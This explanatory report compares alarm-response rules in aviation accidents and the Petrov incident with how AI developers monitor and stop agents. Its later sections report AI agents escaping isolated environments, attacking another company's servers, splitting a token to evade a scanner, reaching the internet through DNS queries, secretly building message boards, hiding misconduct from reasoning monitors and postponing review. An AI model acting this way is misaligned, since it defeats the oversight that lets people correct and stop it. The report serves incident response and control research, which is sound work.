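| 2 min 7 s | The crew shuts down the right engine |
| 7 min 23 s | The captain starts to review the symptoms, but radio messages interrupt him |
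| 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground beside a motorway |

Forty-seven people died, and 74 of the 79 survivors had serious injuries.

The pilots shut down the wrong engine, but they had what looked like good evidence for their choice. The shuddering stopped within two seconds of their throttling that engine back, and the smell cleared after they shut it down. They credited throttling back with stopping the shuddering, but they had also disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and Trimble thinks this probably steadied the damaged left engine.

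Other evidence pointed to the left engine. Its vibration gauge stayed at maximum for about three minutes, and three cabin attendants and many passengers saw fire or sparks coming from the engine. Many of those passengers were puzzled when the captain announced that the trouble was on the right, but none of them mentioned the discrepancy to the cabin crew.

The captain rarely looked at the vibration gauges because he believed they gave false readings, as older ones often had. When US regulators made vibration detectors compulsory in 1974, they acknowledged that the detectors were less reliable than the engines, but judged that the danger of an engine breaking up outweighed the nuisance of false alarms. Some British airlines later had permission to fly with theirs disconnected. The gauges in the new Boeing were much better, but the pilots' training had not drawn attention to the improvement,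 so the captain was still judging them by the false-alarm rate of older gauges.

Trimble says that throttling back the right engine did not by itself lead to the Kegworth accident. He does blame the misdiagnosis on how quickly the pilots acted, which makes the accident look like an argument for diagnosing first. If the instruments had been unclear, though, it would have been appropriate to reduce power on each engine in turn to see which one was vibrating. Boeing's procedure for high vibration also called for reduced power and did not require a shutdown.

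Pilots can restore power to a throttled engine quickly, but restarting one that has been shut down takes longer. In the Kegworth accident, the crew had 54 seconds between the left engine's failure and impact, and could not restart the right engine. The accident is therefore evidence against shutting down an engine before diagnosis, but not against reducing its power. Reducing power still has a drawback, because once the right engine was idling, the crew could no longer see from its instruments that it had been running normally.

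### TWA flight 843

On 30 July 1992, a Lockheed L-1011 with 292 people on board took off from New York for San Francisco. Immediately after lift-off, the stick shaker activated, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The first officer, who was flying, said "You got it." According to the US accident investigators (NTSB, 1992), the captain took over, closed the thrust levers and landed. He braked as hard as he could, then turned off the runway to avoid a barrier at its end. Fire destroyed the aircraft. Everybody escaped, but ten people were injured, one seriously.

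The warning was false. It came from a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. The sensor had malfunctioned nine times before. In a later letter, the NTSB blamed a design that let the defect go undetected, the airline's failure to correct a recurring fault, and poor coordination between the pilots.

The usual rule is to continue a take-off after decision speed unless the aircraft cannot fly. The captain believed this exception applied. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Quotes Pilot on Aborted Takeoff* reports that he told investigators, "It didn't feel like it was going to fly." If he had been right, landing straight ahead might have been the best choice. But the stall warning was false, and because a stall warning would persuade a pilot that an aircraft cannot fly, a false one can lead the pilot to apply an exception meant for rare emergencies.

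Airbus's separate procedure for a stall warning at lift-off avoids this judgement, because it is tolerable whether the warning is true or false.

The nine earlier malfunctions also meant that a warning based on this sensor deserved less trust than a stall warning on an average aircraft. Pilots learn one response for the whole fleet and have no time after lift-off to look up a sensor's history. Mechanics could have acted on that history by replacing the sensor or finding the underlying fault.

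### Qantas flight 72

Computers can act on a false signal before a pilot has time to intervene. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. Three separate units supplied its computers with flight data, including angle of attack. One began to send brief false readings, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to the spikes by pitching the nose down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

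FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. Regaining height could not undo the injuries.

The ATSB noted in an interim report that the other two units were working correctly. The computers therefore had enough information to reject the spikes, but a gap in their software let repeated spikes from a single unit through. Redundant sensors prevent false alarms only if the software compares their readings properly in every case. The computers could probably also have taken longer to compare the readings, since an aircraft close to a stall at 37,000 feet has much more height to recover than one that has just taken off. Airbus later redesigned the software.

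### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases, MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading.

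A pilot could counter a single MCAS command by using a switch to trim the nose back up. But this reset the system, which could then push the nose down again, and this repetition made the commands catastrophic. FAA (2020) lists the repeated commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to fix.

The pilots also lacked the information to diagnose the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, neither aircraft had a cockpit indication that a sensor might have failed, and Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS. Boeing still assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong.

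Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done to prevent the accident. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that MCAS had made the aircraft unrecoverable. After their report left out the NTSB's comments, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). It argued that the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training had also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* (2022).

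Boeing's redesign made MCAS less likely to act on a false reading and less dangerous if it does. MCAS now switches off unless two sensors agree, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, the two readings may differ by up to 5.5 degrees, and MCAS can now push the nose down only once for each high reading.

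Requiring the two sensors to agree makes a miss more likely, because a fault in either one can now stop MCAS from acting when it should. Boeing could accept this because, as Leeham News points out, pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If people could not safely do without a system, switching it off when its sensors disagree would be a poor response.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Shortly after midnight, Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*, protocol required Petrov to report this to his superiors immediately as a confirmed attack. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* says he had 10 minutes to decide. He correctly judged the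 alarm to be false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds.

Physics Today gives his reasons. He expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite system, whose software he helped to maintain, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

Petrov's reasons were not equally strong. Radar could not have detected missiles until minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as time passed. Radar was a valuable check because it worked independently of the satellites, and sunlight on clouds could not have caused the same error in it. The small number of missiles reported was useful evidence immediately, but interpreting it relied on a guess about American strategy. The account of Petrov's reasoning comes largely from what he said years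 later.

The warning could have led to a nuclear launch, which nobody could have reversed. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody can know whether his decision prevented a war.

Passing on a warning is much easier to reverse than launching a missile, so it can reasonably come before diagnosis. The dangerous part of the protocol was that it required Petrov to describe an unconfirmed detection as a confirmed attack, which would have hidden his doubts from the people deciding whether to retaliate. A better rule would have required him to report immediately both what the satellites showed and why he distrusted it.

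### Comparing the cases

The table includes actions people took and ones they failed to take. The third column gives roughly how long people or machines could have waited if the danger was real.

| Action | Reversible? | Time available | Independent evidence | Safe under every plausible cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios: put on masks (not taken) | Yes | Minutes | Passenger masks dropping | Yes |
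| Kegworth: reduce power on each engine in turn (not completed) | Yes | Minutes | Vibration gauges, people in the cabin | Largely |
| Kegworth: shut down one engine | Only with time to restart it | Minutes | The same | No |
| TWA 843: return to the runway | No | Seconds | Airspeed and climb | No |
| Qantas 72: pitch down | Height yes, injuries no | Seconds | Two working data units | No |
| 737 MAX: push the nose down repeatedly | Only if the crew intervened in time | Seconds | A second sensor | No |
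| Petrov: launch missiles (not taken) | No | About 10 minutes | Ground radar | No |

It is more useful to judge a response by whether it would have been safe if the first explanation had been wrong than by whether the signal was true. The Helios horn was a true alarm and the Kegworth vibration was a real symptom, but both crews responded badly. Putting on masks and reducing power meet the safety criterion, but shutting down the engine and returning to the runway do not.

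Extra time helped only when someone used it to get independent evidence. The Kegworth crew had more than 16 minutes between shutting down the right engine and losing the left one, but spent much of it on radio calls, checklists and trying to reprogram the flight computer. The Qantas computers already had independent evidence and needed only a moment to use it. The Überlingen crews could not see each other's advisories, so neither had time to gather the evidence that would have mattered most.

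This comparison benefits from hindsight, because investigators who know the true cause can more easily say which causes were plausible. In some emergencies, no available action is safe under every cause. For example, if the L-1011 had really been unable to fly, continuing the take-off might have killed everyone. In such cases, the people who write the rule have to fall back on an action threshold.

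### Selection bias

Accident reports over-represent responses that ended badly. There may be only a short internal report when a crew puts on masks, descends and lands, and none when a crew correctly ignores a false warning. Investigators mostly see true alarms that people ignored and false alarms to which people or machines responded harmfully.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose crews act at once on 100,000 warnings, and acting causes an accident 1 time in 5,000. They ignore another 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true, and one in five of the true ones leads to an accident.

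| Response | Warnings | Accidents | Accidents per 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 100,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Ignore | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Ignoring a warning was 50 times as dangerous as acting on one, but acting caused twice as many accidents. Someone who read only the accident reports might therefore conclude that crews should act less readily. The bias could run the other way if crews usually ignored the warning. A reader needs the number of warnings in each row to tell which response is safer.

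Investigators sometimes fill in part of the missing record by looking for similar events that did not end in an accident. ATSB found two other cases in which the same kind of data unit had failed similarly without upsetting the aircraft. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes ATSB's finding that Qantas 72 was the only known case of the design flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours. The harmful response was therefore very rare, but whether the protection did more good than harm also depends on how many stalls it prevented, which the figure doesn't include. AAIASB likewise lists earlier pressurisation incidents on four Irish-registered Boeing 737s and another in Norway.

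A successful response can also hide the danger from the next crew. The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics fitted a faulty sensor, and that crew landed safely. The Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), reports that the entry about the defect was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* adds that the maintenance log did not mention that the stick shaker had run continuously or that the crew had used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser.

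Petrov's case is unusual because the alarm he correctly ignored became famous. If a Soviet officer had wrongly believed such a warning and a nuclear war had followed, few people might have been left to investigate. The survival of Petrov's story is therefore poor evidence that officers who distrust missile warnings are usually right.

Airlines can reduce the bias by analysing faults before they lead to an accident. After the TWA accident, FAA's *Analysis of an L-1011 Accident and Review of Maintenance and Quality Assurance* (1994) directed its inspectors to check whether airlines' trend-monitoring programmes were adequate. An adequate programme would have linked the sensor's nine malfunctions before the accident.

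## What developers report about monitors of their AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI has since described how it monitors and stops its agents, and why it has paused their training. Nearly all of this evidence is OpenAI's account of its own systems.

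### What an AI monitor reads

A monitor can read an agent's messages and its tool calls, the commands it uses to run programs or fetch files. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" too. A monitor can also measure activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. Network logs and other machine records show what the agent's programs did, regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

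A model's chain of thought can reveal misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while attacking Hugging Face. But if a developer lowers a model's training reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop. OpenAI has seen this happen, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags something during training. Lowering it might make alarms rarer while the misconduct continued, which would look like an improvement.

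Monitors that judge one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far.

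### From a stream of activity to a few alerts

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-stage system. The early stages use little enough computing power to run on a great deal of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Stage | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
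| Reviewer (an AI model) | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or cheating on a test |
| Investigator (an AI agent) | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task; it can also run code to examine evidence | Cases that may need intervention |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work only | Network logs, other machine records and past incidents | Alerts to people |

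OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many problems as possible, even though this causes false alarms. Another program checks the alarms, so a false alarm at this stage uses only some computing time.

OpenAI includes the random 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. The 5% also lets OpenAI estimate how much misbehaviour the probes miss, which the hospital researchers could not do for their alarms because they judged only the alarms.

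Some work goes straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. This includes all internal use of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and "frontier" reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding good results. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

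An earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent three weeks testing the version that OpenAI used until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. Counting alarms could not have revealed these gaps to staff. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but METR and Redwood did not test the later version.

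When paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes. OpenAI limits paging because of false alarms, though it has not published the false-alarm rate. Only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts about most other work page them only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex use.

### The September escape

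The monitors detected a real escape in September 2026. A model in a training run, which should have had no internet access, reached an outside chatbot through DNS queries, which computers use to look up one another's addresses. The technology site CIOL gives approximate times for what followed.

| Time after the model's request | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | The monitor raises an alert |
| 15 minutes | A person acknowledges it |
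| 2 hours 42 minutes | The training run stops |

More than 90% of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI attributed that part to confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically. A response rule assigning someone to stop the run might have saved more than two hours, while a faster or more accurate monitor would have made little difference.

Several press reports give only the first two times, so readers could think the escape ended within 20 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents the quick alert as having let the team investigate during training. Investigating while training continued may have helped with the diagnosis, but it also gave the model more time to act.

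### Replaying the July incident

In July, OpenAI took much longer to notice that its agents had escaped. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. A security alert on 19 July, about unusual activity involving credentials, led OpenAI to investigate. The incident began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so nobody knows how those monitors would have performed at the time.

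OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this warning would have given its staff time to intervene.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. While investigating the incident, OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve a monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay used those improvements, it shows that the monitors can recognise a known attack, which is easier than recognising a new one.

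The replay also does not measure the false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour, regardless of what the agents were doing, would have passed the same test. To learn whether the alert would have stood out, OpenAI would need to run the monitors at the same settings on weeks of ordinary activity and count the alerts.

The 30-hour lead also helps only if somebody responds. A delay of two and a half hours, like the one in September, would still have left plenty of time. But the July agents were in an evaluation, and under the October arrangements an alert about an evaluation pages staff only during working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, which would avoid this delay. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within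 30 minutes.

### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an ID number. The job sends this number with each request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor orders Control Room to stop a job, the engine refuses that job's requests.

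OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. To cope with the number of requests, the system caches recent permissions for a short time, and a job can continue until its cached permission expires. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If someone had used Control Room as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the model would have stopped less than 16 minutes after its request instead of after 2 hours 42 minutes.

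Control Room is fail-closed, so if it breaks down, the engines reject all requests until it works again. An outage is therefore a spurious trip for every connected job, but an attacker or a misbehaving agent cannot keep a job running by disabling the mechanism that would stop it. When OpenAI announced Control Room, this protection already covered research on its most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days.

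Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. According to CIOL, the research process may continue without further output from the model. A program that an agent had started on another company's server could presumably also keep running. In July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Control Room could have prevented them from planning further steps, but people might still have had to remove what the agents left behind.

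OpenAI has used a gentler version of the act-first rule for the long-running model that split the token. A monitor can pause the model's session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The pause is easy to reverse, but the user who judges the alarm also wants the task finished.

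For customers of OpenAI's most capable models, a similar monitor can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, where the software supports it. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these alerts, so the company may not learn which ones were false.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI also paused larger parts of its work several times in 2026.

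| When | What OpenAI paused | What it knew at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal use of the long-running model | The model had got around its sandbox (its isolated environment) and evaded a scanner |
| 19 July | The evaluations involved in the Hugging Face incident | Someone or something was misusing credentials |
| August | Training of models due for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its next model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities |
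| September | Training of its most advanced models, for 11 days | A model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated |

The July response came closest to action before diagnosis. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on the day of the alert and connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack only the next day. It later quarantined the model mainly responsible, keeping it available for study.

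An earlier response that month went less well. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a server that OpenAI used to supply software packages. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server before the evaluations resumed. The rebuild also unintentionally erased a message board that agents had secretly created on the server. Another team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people leading the response did not know it existed or why it mattered. The agents had built a new message board by 8 July.

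The team was right to act on the crash before understanding it, but the evaluations restarted before anyone knew why the agents could communicate. A rule to act before diagnosis therefore needs a condition for restarting, and should require staff to save a copy of the evidence before rebuilding anything.

The August pause was more a precaution than a response to an alarm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes it to the July incident and to tests suggesting that the next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that another reason was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The largest training run remained on hold after the two-week pause.

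In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training of its most advanced models more widely. One gap in the isolation was a good reason to suspect others. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, and that OpenAI used it to strengthen security. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the models had no internet connection when training resumed.

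Developers can usually resume training from a saved copy of the model, so a pause mainly loses time and leaves expensive computers idle. Each of these pauses followed real misconduct, so none shows how OpenAI handles false alarms. The smaller stops that turned out to be unnecessary would be more informative, but CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many false alerts have led to interventions.

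### Published and unpublished error rates

Developers can measure false alarms most easily for misuse classifiers, which block dangerous requests from users. Anthropic, another AI developer, reported in 2025 that classifiers meant to block help with weapons increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Almost no ordinary users are trying to build weapons, so nearly all the extra refusals must have been false alarms. This rate is weak evidence of how often monitors of agents raise false alarms, because those monitors judge long sequences of actions instead of single requests.

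OpenAI has published much less about the accuracy of its misalignment monitors. It says that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Diario TI points out that OpenAI gives no detection rates.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, outside researchers Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI models as auditors of agents, using records of agents' work that people had already labelled for misconduct. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Hall and Thompson used the 5% rate to compare the auditors, and nobody observed that rate in service. A developer could choose a lower rate but would then miss more misconduct.

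OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means 40% of alarms are real. An auditor that caught 98% of misconduct and had a 5% false-alarm rate would produce this ratio if about 1 record in 30 contained misconduct. If misconduct were rarer, a smaller share of the alarms would be real.

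Hall and Thompson also found that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the records at all. A developer needs to treat such a refusal as a monitor failure, because otherwise an unchecked record could pass as safe.

An AI monitor can also share weaknesses with the model it checks. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts and warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Some of the agents involved in the incident ran on Sol, and OpenAI has also built monitors on it. If a monitor accepts the same excuses as the agent, adding another monitor based on the same model may not help much.

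More independent evidence may follow. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 and will give them access to internal resources, including its monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to examine whether OpenAI would detect a model that was secretly working against it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

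### How many alerts can people review?

The following numbers do not describe any real company. Suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day. Ten of those sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of them. A person takes 20 minutes to review each alert and can spend six hours a day on reviews.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Predictive value | Hours of review per day | Reviewers needed |
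|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,009 | 0.18% | 1,670 | 278 |
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 336 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% | 36 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 19 | 47% | 6 | 1 |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer would need a large department to find nine dangerous sessions a day, while one person could do it if the rate were 0.01%. A developer that did not know where its rate fell in this range could not sensibly decide how many reviewers to hire.

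Screening sessions in successive stages can lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose a first screen flags 5% of safe sessions, an AI reviewer clears 95% of those, and an AI investigator clears 90% of what remains. Only 25 false alarms a day would reach people. But if each of the three stages recognises only 90% of the dangerous sessions it receives, about 7 of the 10 would reach a person, compared with 9 if there were only one stage. The calculation assumes that the stages make independent mistakes. If they share weaknesses, many more false alarms would get through.

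Randomly checking 5% of the sessions that the first screen passes would send the AI reviewer another 4,750 sessions a day, nearly doubling its work. The screen misses one dangerous session a day, so the sample would include one of these only about once every 20 days. Random checks would therefore be a poor way to catch individual agents, and they would need many months to measure the screen's misses reliably.

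A developer could also pause every flagged session until someone reviews it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would needlessly interrupt about 100 sessions a day to stop 9 dangerous ones sooner. By the action threshold, pausing would be worthwhile if letting a dangerous session continue during the review did more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless pause. With a rate of 5%, it would have to do more than about 550 times as much harm as a needless pause.

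## Response rules for monitors of AI systems

A developer can respond to an alarm about an AI agent by holding one command, by withdrawing the model from every customer, or by taking a step in between. Official guidance on this choice is recent, and much of it is voluntary.

### The US key practices

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident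 Response Practices*.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. An incident need not affect anyone outside the company, but NSA's press release (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent got out of its test environment and staff stopped it before it reached anyone, that would be an incident under the document's definition, but a reader of the press release might not count it as one.

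When an alarm sounds, staff can rarely tell whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", as the agencies' definition of a control incident requires. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the attack falls outside the definition. A response rule therefore has to depend on what the agent did, and staff can decide later whether the event was a control incident.

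NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to write a policy in advance for responding to each defined scenario, and to build the means to enforce it automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, failures of controls, and monitor outages or tampering. An outage is a reason to stop an agent even without direct evidence that it has misbehaved, because the absence of alarms is reassuring only while the monitor works.

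National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice that, once an incident begins, developers should automatically shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones, revoke any credentials it obtained and rebuild the environments it compromised. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that whether to pause similar agents depends on severity. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each developer must draw up its own scale.

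Developers should also save whatever the investigation needs of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its environment and tamper-resistant logs, including commands that the controls rejected. Staff should copy this evidence first, because rebuilding a server can destroy it, as happened to the agents' message board at OpenAI in July. National Law Review notes that keeping so much data may conflict with a company's privacy and retention rules, which lawyers should sort out before an incident.

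Before restarting an agent, developers should fix the weaknesses it exploited and confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the remaining risk. Pilots, by contrast, return to their assigned height as soon as they hear "Clear of conflict". The stricter condition makes sense for agents because a weakness in an agent's isolation remains until someone fixes it, whereas another aircraft flies away even if nobody understands why it came close.

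### Guidance for systems in use

The US practices mainly address developers who are still training or testing an agent. The EU's AI Act (2024) also covers systems in use, but its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency, have not yet taken effect.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to notice anomalies, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The organisation need not know the cause before acting, but the Act does not specify how reliable an alarm must be to count as a reason.

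The Act also contains a verify-first rule. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The Act makes exceptions for policing and border control. Acting on a false match could mean detaining an innocent person, which is much more harmful than a company needlessly suspending a piece of software.

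To help preserve evidence after a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that conventional incident-response frameworks do not deal adequately with AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation may not understand how far an incident has spread, which could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". The institute therefore proposes judging systems by how well people can observe and contain them. It says that its document is not a list of best practices.

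Suppose a bank runs 40 agents on the same model and one emails a customer's records to a stranger. If staff can use the logs to trace the fault to an email tool that only three agents use, the bank can pause those three. Without such logs, it may have to pause all 40. The US advice to pause similar agents has the same weakness, because staff have to know how the agents are similar. A needless pause during training mostly delays the developer, but a bank's customers would notice one immediately.

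An operator may be unable to stop some emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If an agent broke its limits but stopped when its operator intervened, that could be a control incident without being a loss of control. A response rule for loss of control is incomplete if it ends with the operator pressing a button, because the companies that supply the agent's computers and network connections would also need to know whom to contact and what to switch off.

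NIST is still developing its wider guidance. According to NIST, its report AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to collect current practices and problems in monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST also plans to adapt its general advice on cybersecurity incidents, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part may cover malfunctions and other unintended actions, since a technically secure system can still do harm.

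### Five steps and who pays for them

The steps available after an alarm range from holding one action to withdrawing the model.

| Step | Main cost | Who bears it | Reversibility | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | A short wait | The user | Easy, unless the action was urgent | The rest of the session |
| Pause the session | Late or half-finished work | The user and anyone waiting for the result | Usually easy from a saved state | Programs the agent has already started |
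| Revoke access | New credentials; failures in other software that shares the old ones | The customer's engineers | Hours of work | Anything that does not need the credentials |
| Stop similar runs | Idle computers, many delayed tasks | The developer during training, customers afterwards | Possible, but slow | Related agents that staff failed to identify |
| Withdraw the model | Loss of every service built on it | Customers and the people they serve | Slow, and some harm is permanent | Copies outside the developer's control |

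A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take the last step at all.

Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being true, and waiting to check a true alarm would do $20,000 of harm. If a needless pause costs $50, the action threshold for pausing is about 0.25%, so the developer should pause at once. If needlessly revoking access costs $500, the threshold is about 2.4%, so the developer should wait for more evidence before revoking it. For stopping 1,000 similar runs at $50 each, the threshold is about 71%. It would be lower if those runs were likely to do the same harm, because waiting would then do more damage.

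An operator does not have to take the steps in order. If an agent has already reached another company's computers, its operator should revoke its access without first trying a gentler step. The operator needs to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alarm. If a pause expires after half an hour, an agent paused while the reviewer is asleep will resume without review.

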